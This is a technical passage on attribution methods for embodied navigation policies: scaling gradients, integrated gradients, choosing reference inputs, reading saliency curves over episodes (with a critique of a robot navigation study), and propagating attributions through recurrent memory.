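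*Towards Explainable Embodied AI* (Jain, 2021), a master's thesis on explaining the decisions of simulated agents, illustrates this point with the function $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If $w_1$ is 1000 and $w_2$ is 0.01, the first input seems far more important, but this holds only if both inputs have values of the same order of magnitude. Pixels within one colour image meet that condition, but colour and depth often do not, because a program may store colour as numbers from 0 to 255 and depth in metres. Dividing the colour values by 255 before they enter the network, and adjusting its weights to match, multiplies all the colour gradients by 255 without changing the agent's actions.

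One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the standard deviation of its input over a set of episodes, which estimates how much the score changes when the input varies by a typical amount. If the standard deviation is 0.5 radians for the goal direction and 0.3 for the blocked share, the invented policy's GPS value is 1.5 at both moments, while its depth value rises from 0 to 1.2. Using degrees gives the same 1.5, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. The GPS curve is still flat, however, because the rescaled gradient still measures the score's sensitivity to GPS rather than how much GPS contributes to the score.

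Real policies add a complication, because many of them receive the cosine and sine of the goal direction instead of the angle. These two numbers can't vary independently, since their squares always add up to 1. Suppose the goal is straight ahead, so the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, and the gradients are 5 for the cosine and 1 for the sine. Their combined length is about 5.1. But a small turn changes the sine and leaves the cosine almost constant, so turning by 0.1 radians changes the score by only about 0.1. Most of the apparent sensitivity concerns inputs that can never occur. The chain rule gives the gradient for the angle itself:

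$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta} = -\sin\theta\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \cos\theta} + \cos\theta\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \sin\theta}$$

### Does the lidar outweigh the goal?

The units and the choice of target score both matter for a recent comparison of sensors. *Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a virtual-reality display that outlines the objects with the most influence on a simulated robot's speed. Of the 17 inputs to the robot's policy, 15 are lidar distances, each the shortest reading in one sector around the robot, with a detection range of 6 metres. The other two are the distance and direction of the goal. The policy outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

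They computed the gradient of the forward speed with respect to all 17 inputs, without multiplying by the inputs. The gradients for the goal were centred on zero and closer to it than those for the lidar, so they concluded that the policy "primarily focuses on the lidar input".

The researchers do not mention scaling the inputs, so the comparison has no common unit. Suppose the robot drives 0.05 metres per second faster for each extra metre of free space. If the lidar entries are in metres, the gradient is 0.05. If the researchers had divided these entries by the 6-metre range before training, the same behaviour would give a gradient of 0.3. The goal's distance and direction also have different units. The researchers rescale only the lidar gradients to a range of 0 to 1, after computing them, to set the thickness of the outlines.

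The target score may also understate the importance of the goal's direction. This direction probably affects mainly the turning speed, which the analysis leaves out. Even its effect on forward speed could be hard to detect. For example, a robot with a forward speed of $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle to its goal, would slow down whenever it wasn't facing the goal. The gradient is $-\sin\theta$, which is zero when the goal is straight ahead, negative when it is on the right and positive when it is on the left. Over many situations these values would centre on zero, as they do in the study, even though the goal's direction completely determines the speed. The test scenes make small values more likely, because the robot started every scene facing its goal and drove for only three seconds.

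The conclusion may be correct, but these gradients do not establish it. A fair test would include the turning speed, multiply each gradient by its input's standard deviation, and compare the total for the 15 lidar entries with the total for the two goal entries. The study's main result does not depend on this conclusion, since it concerns whether 24 participants could rank objects by their lidar scores more accurately with the outlines than without.

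### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution". Its example model predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments, as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks more important. But if the investor puts 10,000 dollars into the first and 100 into the second (invented amounts), the first contributes 10,500 dollars and the second only 1,000.

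Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives a simple global attribution called gradient times input. For the invented policy with the open view, the attribution is 2.4 for GPS and 0 for depth, which matches the two terms of the logit. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units, since 0.8 radians times 3 and 45.8 degrees times 0.052 both give about 2.4.

The method is less accurate with the blocked view. It correctly gives GPS $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, but it gives depth $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ although the depth term is only 1.6. The two values add up to 3.9, about twice the actual logit of 1.9. This happens because the method applies the current gradient of 4 to the whole range from 0 to 0.9, but the first 0.5 of that range has no effect on the logit.

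Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + t\,(x - x')\Big)\,dt$$

Starting from $\theta = 0$ and $o = 0$, the gradient for the blocked share is 0 until $o$ reaches 0.5, then 4 until $o$ reaches 0.9. Its average is $4 \times 0.4/0.9$, or about 1.78, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.6. The value for GPS is again 0.3, so the total is 1.9. Ancona and colleagues explain that the attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the reference input, a property known as completeness.

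| Blocked view | GPS | Depth | Sum | Actual logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 | no meaning | 1.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Integrated gradients also handles the opposite case, where a response has already levelled off. In the earlier box example, the gradient for depth was zero. Averaging the gradients from a clear view to the blocked one includes the stretch where the response was still rising, which gives depth its full contribution of 2.0.

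This method takes more computation, because a program approximates the integral by computing the gradient at many points on the line. With 10 equally spaced points, ending at the actual input, depth gets 1.8 instead of 1.6, and with 100 it gets 1.62. Completeness can be used to check the approximation, since a sum far from the actual difference means that there are too few points.

Completeness does not determine how to divide an effect that two inputs produce jointly. For the filter that needs both a colour edge and a depth edge, integrated gradients from zero assigns 0.3 to each, which sums to the response of 0.6. Setting either edge alone to zero removes the full 0.6, so the two effects sum to 1.2. Both results are valid, because half the response is a fair share for each input and the filter needs both inputs to respond.

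DeepLIFT is a faster method that approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation in most of their tests. But it gave meaningless results and lost completeness on recurrent networks that multiply signals together, as an LSTM does in its gates. The GRU in the robot study also has multiplying gates, so integrated gradients is the safer choice for both kinds of policy.

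### Percentages for each input

Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, applied gradient times input at the layer where the inputs join. They studied four policies trained on ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in simulated rooms, such as putting a slice of tomato in the fridge. The policies receive the current image, a written instruction and the previous action. For each number $x_i$ that enters the joining layer, the attribution is

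$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the most likely action. Squaring the attributions that belong to one input, adding them up and taking the square root gives one value for that input, known as the L2 norm. They then expressed the three values as percentages.

They ran the trained policies on 100 of the 820 validation episodes from buildings that also appeared in training. For comparison, they computed the same percentages for untrained policies, using five random sets of starting weights for each design.

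| Policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFRED baseline | Mostly previous action | Fairly balanced, image somewhat ahead |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Instruction slightly ahead |
| Episodic Transformer | Mostly previous action and image | Image far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Fairly balanced, image somewhat ahead |

The untrained policies are the most useful part of the design. Three of the four have very uneven percentages even though they have learned nothing, so the unevenness must come from the architecture and the random weights. A navigation study that reports 70 percent for the camera and 30 percent for GPS therefore needs the same control. If the untrained network already has a 70–30 split, the same split after training is weak evidence that the policy learned to rely on the camera.

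Jain and colleagues also note that the better-performing designs were less lopsided before training. This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only four policies and they differed in many other ways.

The percentages also depend on the way of combining many attributions into one number. Take the block sizes of the *DD-PPO* network, and suppose that each of the 512 image numbers has an attribution of 0.01 and each of the 32 goal numbers one of 0.04:

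| Way of combining | Image | Goal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| L2 norm | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The image is four times as important by the first measure, equally important by the second and a quarter as important by the third. Jain and colleagues chose the L2 norm because it includes every number but gives little weight to the many that are close to zero, and they acknowledge that this choice may affect the results. All three measures ignore signs. If half of the image numbers raise an action's score and the other half lower it by the same amount, the image gets a large percentage but has no net effect on the score. A signed sum avoids this, so it is worth reporting alongside the L2 norm.

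Two further choices limit what the ALFRED percentages show. The target is a probability, so if the results are averaged over steps before being converted to percentages, steps where a policy is uncertain count for more. The researchers also fed the policies observations from expert demonstrations, because the policies often got stuck when acting on their own, for example in front of a wall. The results therefore describe how the policies respond in situations an expert would reach, whereas people studying a robot usually want to know which sensor mattered in the situations the robot reached itself.

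### Choosing the reference input

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey conclude that all such methods rely on assumptions. They report an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference input, which is commonly zero, the average input, examples drawn from the training data, or a blurred version of an image.

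Zero is a poor baseline for the goal direction, because $\theta = 0$ is informative. It means that the goal is straight ahead, which is often why an agent keeps walking. On a straight stretch towards the goal, both gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero assign GPS a contribution of 0, even though the agent may be relying on GPS alone. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) makes the same point about a feature that encodes four categories as 0 to 3, where zero is itself a category.

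Other references give other answers. For the turn with the open view, where $\theta$ is 0.8, the contribution of GPS to the logit for RIGHT is:

| Reference direction | Contribution of GPS |
|---|---|
| Straight ahead (0) | 2.4 |
| Equally far to the left (−0.8) | 4.8 |
| Same as the actual direction (0.8) | 0 |
| Directly behind, written as $\pi$ | −7.0 |
| Directly behind, written as $-\pi$ | 11.8 |

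Each value is correct for a different comparison. The 2.4 compares the agent's preference for turning right with the weaker preference it would have if the goal were ahead, and the 4.8 compares it with the preference it would have if the goal were on the other side. The last two rows describe the same physical situation and differ only because the angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ behind the agent.

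Replacing the angle with its cosine and sine removes the jump, but the difficulty remains. If the distance, cosine and sine are all zero, the zero distance means that the agent has arrived and should stop. No direction has a cosine and sine that are both zero, so the policy has never encountered this input in training. Using the average values doesn't help if the goal directions are spread evenly around the agent, because the average cosine and sine are then also zero.

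Depth has a similar problem. If the invented policy received the free share of the left view, $f = 1 - o$, instead of the blocked share, its depth term would be $4\max(0, 0.5 - f)$ and it would act exactly as before. With the blocked view, $f$ is 0.1 and the gradient is −4, so gradient times input gives −0.4 instead of 3.6. The obstacle that caused the right turn now seems to count against it. This happens because multiplying by the input implicitly compares the input with zero, which now means a completely blocked view. Integrated gradients gives 1.6 in both versions if the reference is a clear view each time.

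Sampling whole observations avoids impossible inputs. In the thesis, Jain drew reference states from the trained policy's own episodes, because a reinforcement-learning agent's training data changes as the agent improves. For a simulated moon lander, Jain sampled 1,000 states, explained the policy's decisions in 200 of them and used the other 800 as the reference. In navigation, however, a competent agent probably faces its goal much of the time, so a sample from its own episodes would consist largely of goal directions near zero, and GPS would again appear unimportant on straight stretches. Sampling random positions and headings in the same buildings would make GPS appear more important there.

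Jain concludes that attributions for the same policy are sensitive to the reference, but the thesis does not compare results from different references side by side. Evidence from other fields supports this conclusion. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) cites an earlier finding that saliency maps made with integrated gradients can change significantly with the colour of the reference image. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* tested several references with four attribution methods on tabular data, and found that the choice of reference can greatly affect how well the attributions separate the classes.

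*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measured how much each input contributed to a robot arm's success in 30 simulated tasks by replacing inputs during parts of a task and running it again. Camera images were replaced with an average image, a grey image, a blurred image or noise. The sizes of the contributions varied with the replacement, but their order was fairly stable, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. This supports reporting the order of the sensors with more confidence than the exact percentages.

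However, they varied only the replacement for the images. They always replaced the robot's readings of its own state with the average reading, and the instruction with an empty text. The result therefore doesn't show whether the choice of replacement matters for the goal vector, which is more like the robot's readings than like an image.

Because colour and depth are each partly predictable from the other, it is also unclear what it means for one of them to be absent. Suppose a policy uses only depth, and the colour image always shows whether the view is blocked. The depth term is 1.6 in the half of scenes where the view is blocked and 0 in the other half, so its average is 0.8. In a blocked scene, the contributions must add up to the difference from this average, $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$.

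Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to define a missing input, which agree only when the inputs are independent. The first replaces the missing image with images from other scenes. Depth then gets the whole 0.8 and colour gets nothing, which matches how the network works, but many of the combined inputs are contradictory, such as a box in the colour image and free floor in the depth image. The second avoids these contradictions by averaging over only those depth images that fit the colour image, but either image alone is then enough to predict the full 1.6. The Shapley value, which averages an input's added effect over every order of revealing the inputs, therefore gives colour and depth 0.4 each.

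The second definition assigns half of the importance to a sensor that the policy ignores. It is suitable for finding out which images carry information about the right action. The definition that replaces the image independently is better for finding out which sensor the policy uses, as long as the replacements are realistic enough for the policy to respond to them normally.

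## Reading the maps over an episode

A saliency map for one step shows which part of the image mattered most at that moment, but not whether the camera mattered more then than at other times. To compare steps, an analyst reduces each map to a single number and plots the numbers over the episode as an importance curve. Sadek and colleagues drew such curves for a policy on a real robot and concluded that it attended to visual information when necessary. Each rise in their curves has other possible explanations, only some of which can be ruled out.

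### From maps to a curve

The simplest importance curve adds up the Grad-CAM map at each step:

$$I_t = \sum_{i,j} M_{t,ij}$$

Here $M_{t,ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map at step $t$, before any rescaling. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so this sum leaves out regions that count against the action. The analyst can include them by skipping that step and summing the absolute values of the map. Sadek and colleagues write that their curve corresponds to "the accumulated gradients", so they may have summed gradients without multiplying them by the feature maps. Such a curve can be high even when the features are missing from the image, because a gradient measures how the output would change if they appeared.

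The analyst has to add up the values before rescaling the maps, which is easy to get wrong because common software rescales them automatically. The Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts each map's smallest value and then divides by the largest result. MONAI, a library for medical images, also rescales maps to a fixed range by default, but it sets the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0, so high importance appears as a low number.

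The invented maps below have 3 by 2 cells and cover three steps of one episode in which a robot approaches a wall of boxes.

| Step | Top row | Bottom row | Sum | Sum after rescaling each map from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 20 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 22 | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

The original sums rise throughout. After rescaling, steps 10 and 20 look identical, although the values at step 20 are 50 times as large. Step 22 has the highest original sum but the lowest rescaled sum, because its map is almost uniform and subtracting the smallest value removes most of it. An obstacle that fills the view could well produce such a map, so rescaling each frame separately can make the highest sum in an episode look like the lowest. Dividing all maps by the largest value in the episode instead keeps them comparable.

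In the virtual-reality display of de Heuvel and colleagues, the program rescales the lidar gradients separately at every step. An object can therefore get the thickest outline even when the lidar hardly affects the robot's speed. This rescaling suited their experiment, in which participants ranked five objects at a single moment. The rankings had a mean correlation of 0.52 with the attribution scores when participants saw the outlines and 0.42 when they did not. But participants could not have learned from the outlines when during the drive the obstacles mattered most.

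The curve is easier to interpret next to the action taken, the probabilities of all four actions, and the distance to the goal over the same episode. On a real robot, the distance travelled also helps. Sadek and colleagues found that their robot needed far more actions than the simulated one to cover the same path, partly because of thick carpets. Ten steps of high importance could therefore come from a robot that drove two metres or from one stuck on the edge of a carpet.

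The curve can also change just because the agent changes its action. If the target score is always the logit of the chosen action, the target switches to a different logit when the agent turns. As an invented example, suppose the map always sums to 1 for FORWARD and to 3 for LEFT and RIGHT. An agent that goes FORWARD, FORWARD, LEFT, RIGHT, FORWARD produces the curve 1, 1, 3, 3, 1. The curve rises at the turns even though the camera's influence on each logit never changed. Drawing one curve per action avoids this, as does using the difference between the same two logits at every step.

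### The robot study and its agents

Sadek and colleagues tested a LoCoBot robot in a furnished 19th-century French castle and a modern office building. They scanned both buildings in 3D, loaded the scans into the *Habitat* simulator and generated 50,000 training episodes for each. They kept one region of each building out of training. The real-world tests consisted of 11 episodes in the castle and 10 in the offices, covering both the training regions and those left out. Some furniture had moved since the scans. They presented the results at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2022.

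They compared three kinds of agent, which had all trained only in simulation and ran on the robot without any adaptation to real images:

- The Gibson agent trained in 72 buildings from the Gibson collection of 3D scans and had never encountered either test building.
- The targeted agents, one per building, trained only in the scan of the building where they would be tested.
- The fine-tuned agents started with the Gibson training and continued in the scan of their test building.

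| Building | Agent | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the robot (%) | SPL on the robot (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | Gibson | 72.7 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Castle | Targeted | 100 | 72.7 | 51.2 |
| Castle | Fine-tuned | 100 | 90.9 | 79.7 |
| Offices | Gibson | 100 | 50.0 | 31.7 |
| Offices | Targeted | 70.0 | 80.0 | 47.1 |
| Offices | Fine-tuned | 100 | 100 | 92.2 |

A single episode changes the success rate by 9 or 10 points, so small differences mean little. In the castle, the Gibson agent even succeeded more often on the real robot (11 episodes) than in simulation (8). The fine-tuned agents' results are the most convincing, with 20 successes in 21 real episodes. In the offices, their SPL was almost as high as the 92.8 of the standard ROS planner, which had a full map.

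Sadek and colleagues don't say which of these agents produced their saliency maps. The maps could describe a policy that nearly always reaches its goal, if they came from a fine-tuned agent, or one that fails half the time, if they came from the Gibson agent in the offices. Unlike the Gibson agent, the targeted and fine-tuned agents could also have learned parts of the building's layout, and might then need little help from the camera to detect where a corridor turns.

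The number of episodes used for the maps is also unclear. The figures show two episodes with boxes, one with an L-shaped route, and six single images. Sadek and colleagues write that they checked "several episodes" for one finding. They describe their public code as an interface that lets the robot replace the simulator, and they don't mention releasing the code for the maps.

The curves in the figures are titled "Depth Saliency", although colour and depth share an encoder. *Habitat* offers indirect support for the title. It compared agents without a camera, with colour, with depth and with both, and only agents with depth coped with buildings from a different collection of scans. Depth is therefore the more likely source of useful information in an unfamiliar building. But the comparison measured how well agents perform, so it can't show which image produced a particular gradient.

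### Boxes on the route and beside it

For their main test, Sadek and colleagues placed cardboard boxes in front of the goal, so that the goal vector pointed along a blocked path. They show the maps for steps 18, 22 and 23. The bright regions cover the boxes as they come into view, and the importance curve peaks when the boxes block the robot completely. The robot turned left at step 22 and right at step 23, which they call a counter-action. It then drove a half-circle around the boxes, and the importance fell until the robot reached the goal.

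To test whether the boxes drew attention simply because they stood out, rather than because they were in the way, Sadek and colleagues ran a control episode with the same boxes in view but off the route. The maps showed much less attention to depth than before, or none, except at step 16, when according to the researchers the policy had to check whether the boxes might block it.

The control episode is a strength of the study. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) lists the size, colour and edges of objects among the properties that can affect a saliency map. Since the boxes had the same colours and edges in both episodes, their appearance alone can't easily explain the peak.

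Apparent size is harder to rule out. Boxes on the route grow until they fill the picture, while boxes beside the route probably stay smaller and leave at the edge. If every cell showing a box has a value of 0.5, a distant box covering one of six cells adds 0.5 to the curve and a wall of boxes covering all six adds 3, so the curve rises sixfold without any cell becoming more important.

Averaging the saliency over the area of the boxes would correct for their size, but a 3 by 2 grid is too coarse to separate a box from the floor around it. Nearer boxes also both look larger and are more urgent to avoid, so the two effects are hard to separate. A better control would keep the robot and the boxes in place and move the goal, so that the boxes block the way in only one case. If the agent has just started and its memory is empty, the two cases differ only in the goal vector.

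The control episode also doesn't rule out indecision, which raises the gradient of an action's probability. An undecided agent might turn left and then right, whereas an agent with a clear path has less reason to hesitate. The action probabilities at steps 18, 22 and 23 would help show whether the agent was undecided.

A change in the target logit could also contribute. Steps 22 and 23 are turns, whereas a robot with a clear path mostly moves forward. If the turning logits generally respond more strongly to the camera than the FORWARD logit does, the curve would peak when the robot is in front of the boxes and stay low in the control episode.

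The explanation of step 16 is the weakest part of the argument. A gradient cannot show whether the agent was checking for a blockage or the boxes were just briefly close to the camera. A flat curve would have supported the researchers' conclusion, yet they interpreted the rise as support too. Beylier and colleagues warn about this kind of after-the-fact reasoning, and cite a 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues which found that researchers had tested only 7 percent of interpretability claims experimentally. It would have been more informative to make a prediction before the run, such as that the curve rises only when a box is less than a metre away and in the middle of the view.

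The two episodes provide some evidence that the policy responded to the boxes' position as well as their appearance. But they are a single pair, and the image, the actions and probably the agent's confidence all differed between them. Repeating both arrangements from several starting positions would show how much the curves vary by chance.

### The L-shaped route

Another episode followed an L-shaped route, with maps for steps 9, 53 and 69. According to Sadek and colleagues, the policy made no use of depth in the first part, which was mostly forward moves. Depth became much more important when the robot had to find the turning point and choose between FORWARD and RIGHT. They conclude that the policy uses the camera when choosing whether to change direction.

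The alternative explanations for the peak at the boxes also apply to the jump. The agent is undecided between two actions, and the target score changes when it first turns after a long straight stretch. The low importance before the corner probably does not mean that the policy did not use the camera at all.

If the first leg is 6 metres long and the second runs 3 metres to the right, the goal starts 27 degrees to the right of straight ahead and is 72 degrees to the right after 5 metres. An agent that followed only the goal vector would have turned right long before the corner. Something else kept this agent going forward, such as the wall in the depth image, its memory of earlier images, or a layout learned in training.

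A low gradient is compatible with all of these, even with the wall, whose effect on the score may have levelled off. A low value on the curve therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored the input. It also matters which agent is being studied, because the Gibson agent could not have learned the layout. The boxes are more informative on this point, since they were probably not in the scans and no agent could have learned to expect them.

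### Stopping and the flat GPS curve

When the agent called STOP at the goal, the maps showed little or no visual importance. Sadek and colleagues find this unsurprising because the agent can decide to stop from the distance value alone. That is plausible, since success depends only on how far from the goal the agent stops. But if the maps were computed from the action's probability, the gradient would also be low when the agent was almost certain of its action.

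This explanation seems to conflict with their other result, that the importance of GPS "stayed relatively flat" over the episode. If the distance triggers STOP, the STOP logit should become sensitive to it near the goal, and the GPS curve should rise. At least two explanations could reconcile the results. The response to distance may already have levelled off when the agent called STOP. Or, if the curve combines distance and direction, a fall in the importance of direction may have offset a rise in the importance of distance. Plotting distance and direction separately, with the STOP logit as the target during the last ten steps or so, would help to decide between these explanations.

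The only evidence for the flat GPS result is one sentence, because the published curves cover only the visual input. Even if the gradient is flat, the GPS input's contribution could still change over the episode.

### Maps for the actions the agent did not take

Sadek and colleagues also report that the maps tend to highlight the region the agent is about to enter, with the left of the image bright before left turns and the right bright before right turns. They checked this finding in several episodes. They show one example map for a left turn, one for a right turn, two for forward moves and two for STOP.

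The simplest reading is that the policy detects a free passage on one side and turns towards it. Alternatively, the LEFT logit may respond strongly to the left of the image whatever the scene contains. A policy that flattens its feature maps has separate weights for each location, and training could give the left side large weights for left turns. Standard Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, which removes most of this effect. But Sadek and colleagues write that they overlaid the gradient itself, which would show this effect.

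Maps for other actions can distinguish between these explanations. For a given step, the analyst runs the policy once and then computes the gradient of each of the four logits, which gives four maps for the same image. The table shows the share of brightness that would fall on the left half of the image for two invented policies.

| What determines the bright side | LEFT map, passage on the left | RIGHT map, same image | LEFT map, passage on the right |
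|---|---|---|---|
| The action being explained | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The position of the passage | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The maps for the chosen left turn are equally bright on the left in both policies, so more examples of that kind would not distinguish the policies, but the other two columns do. A real policy could fall between these extremes, with both the side of the turn and the position of the passage affecting the map.

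Maps for other actions would also clarify the box episode. If the boxes made the robot turn at step 22, they should count against FORWARD, so a FORWARD map that keeps negative values should be negative over them. A map of the difference between the LEFT and RIGHT logits would then show why the robot turned left at step 22 and right at step 23. If hardly any part of the image affects that difference, the camera input may have made the robot turn without determining which way.

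*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) builds this comparison into its method, VisionMask, which trains a second network to explain a finished policy by producing one saliency map per action, with values between 0 and 1. But the second network can make mistakes of its own. For an agent with only four actions, computing four gradients is simpler and needs no further training.

### Related studies since 2021

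*Towards Explainable Navigation and Recounting* (Poppi, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2023) has a similar aim, but its saliency maps explain captions rather than actions. Its agent explores simulated buildings and describes what it sees. Whenever at least five objects are in view, a captioning network writes a sentence such as "A living room with a couch and a table", and the system draws a saliency map for that image.

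The map comes from the image encoder of the captioning network. The navigation policy is a separate network that receives small greyscale images. The formula resembles Grad-CAM's, but the weight of each feature map is its own average value instead of its average gradient:

$$\text{CAAM} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \bar{A}^k A^k\Big)$$

where $\bar{A}^k$ is the average of feature map $A^k$ over all its cells. The formula contains no action and no score, so the map would be the same whether the agent turned left or right. Poppi and colleagues also analyse each image on its own and do not follow the maps over an episode. One part of their method would still be useful for the box experiment. They average the map over the outline of each object, so an object doesn't score higher merely because it is larger.

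Beylier and colleagues plot saliency over the course of training rather than over an episode. As the agent learns, they repeatedly add up the saliency of all pixels that belong to an object, or of all inputs from one sensor. They use the same 50 inputs each time, so any change in the curve must come from the network. During an episode, the network stays the same and the images change. A rise in the curve can then reflect a change in what the camera shows, such as a larger or more colourful object, even if the agent uses its sensors in the same way as before.

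Experiments suggest that summed saliency can be informative under controlled conditions. In the video game Breakout, agents trained with two learning algorithms had about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks, while agents trained with two others had about 20 percent. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first group fail almost completely but hardly affected the second. In another experiment, a simulated arm had to press the correct button. Agents trained with buttons that changed position had more saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones, as expected if vision matters more when the buttons move.

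*Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2021 study. Three of the earlier study's four researchers, Bono, Chidlovskii and Wolf, also worked on it. The team analysed 262 episodes with a fast-moving physical robot to find out what kind of reasoning emerges when a policy learns to map observations directly to actions. With that many episodes, a researcher could check whether visual importance regularly peaks in front of obstacles, which a single pair of box episodes cannot establish.

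## Accounting for what the agent remembers

The maps discussed so far explain an action using only the agent's current image. But the policy also uses its recurrent state, which carries information from earlier images, and the usual Grad-CAM procedure treats this state as fixed. An obstacle seen three steps earlier can therefore determine the agent's action without appearing on the map.

This can easily happen when a robot drives around an obstacle. Once it has turned away from a box, the camera shows open floor, but the box is still beside the robot, which would hit it if it turned back towards the goal too early. In the robot study, Sadek and colleagues found that visual importance fell while the robot drove its half-circle around the boxes. Their curve covers only the current image, so it leaves out anything the GRU had stored. The robot's memory of the boxes could still have affected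 its steering while the curve fell.

An invented policy with a one-number memory shows the gap. Its recurrent state is

$$h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the image at step $t$ shows an obstacle and 0 if it does not. The logit for LEFT equals $h_t$, the logit for FORWARD is fixed at 0.4, and the other two are lower. An obstacle was in view three steps ago, with none before or since. The logit for LEFT is then $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so the agent turns left. Without the old image the logit would be 0, and the agent would go forward.

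| Image | Obstacle signal | Gradient of the LEFT logit | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps ago | 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Two steps ago | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One step ago | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Current | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither a curve of accumulated gradients nor a Grad-CAM map would lead the analyst to the obstacle. The current image has the largest gradient although it contributes nothing, so the curve would show high importance for a picture of empty floor. The Grad-CAM map multiplies the gradient by the feature, which is 0, so it would be blank, as if the camera had played no part in the turn.

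*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much can depend on memory. In an office, a robot with a standard LSTM kept looping between two dead ends and never reached its goal, but it succeeded with a memory module designed for spatial information.

### Maps for earlier images

The remedy is to extend the gradient calculation back through the memory:

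1. Save the inputs of every step, and the recurrent state at the start of a window of $n$ steps.
2. Rerun the policy through the window with gradient recording turned on, keeping the recurrent state connected from one step to the next. Check that the action probabilities match the original run.
3. Take the same target score as for a single map, at the last step only.
4. Run one backward pass from this score to the feature maps of every image in the window.
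5. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each image from its own feature maps and gradients. Lay it over the image from that step, and use one colour scale for all the maps.

The formulas for a single map still apply, except that the gradient, $\partial y_t / \partial A^{k,s}_{ij}$, now links the target score at step $t$ to feature map $k$ of the image from an earlier step $s$. In the example, a window of four images gives three blank maps and one with the value 0.512, for the image that shows the obstacle. The same backward pass gives gradients for the earlier goal vectors and previous actions, which the recurrent state also carries forward.

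The window has to be long enough to include the inputs that noticeably affect the action. To check this, the analyst can rerun the policy over the window, starting with an empty memory. If the action probabilities change noticeably, an input from before the window affects the action. In the example, the last three images alone give a LEFT logit of 0, while the last four give the full 0.512.

Grad-CAM needs gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer, so the program can run the encoder once per image, store the output, and repeat only the calculations that come after it. In the *DD-PPO* network this output is 2,048 numbers per image, or about 2.5 megabytes for 300 steps at four bytes per number. Computing gradients for individual pixels takes far more storage because the program must also keep the encoder's intermediate results for every image.

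A bigger problem is the number of maps. In a 100-step episode, making a map for each action and every image up to that point produces 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 maps. The analyst can sum each map, arrange the sums in a grid with one row per action and one column per image, and look only at the maps with high sums. The diagonal of this grid is the importance curve of the current image.

### Why gradients fade or grow

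In the example, each step further back multiplies the gradient by 0.8. After 10 steps it is 0.11, and after 30 steps 0.0012. If the factor were 1.1 instead, the gradient would be 2.6 after 10 steps and 17 after 30. A real recurrent state has hundreds of numbers, so the factor at each step is a matrix of derivatives, and the chain rule multiplies these matrices together:

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_t}\left(\prod_{i=s+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}$$

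Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) worked out this product for an LSTM in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found that over many steps it depends mainly on the forget gate, whose values, between 0 and 1, set how much of the memory the network keeps at each step.

Fading is correct in the one-number policy, because an older obstacle really does add less to the score. But a gradient can also vanish while the memory stays intact. Suppose the recurrent state is

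$$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$$

where tanh is a function that levels off at −1 and 1. An obstacle in view three steps ago raises the state from 0 to 0.995, and it stays there with no obstacle in view. The policy remembers the obstacle almost perfectly, but the gradient for the old image is less than one millionth, because a slightly stronger or weaker obstacle would have led to the same state. If the old image had shown no obstacle, the gradient would have been $3^4 = 81$. The same network can therefore have vanishing or very large gradients, depending on what it has seen.

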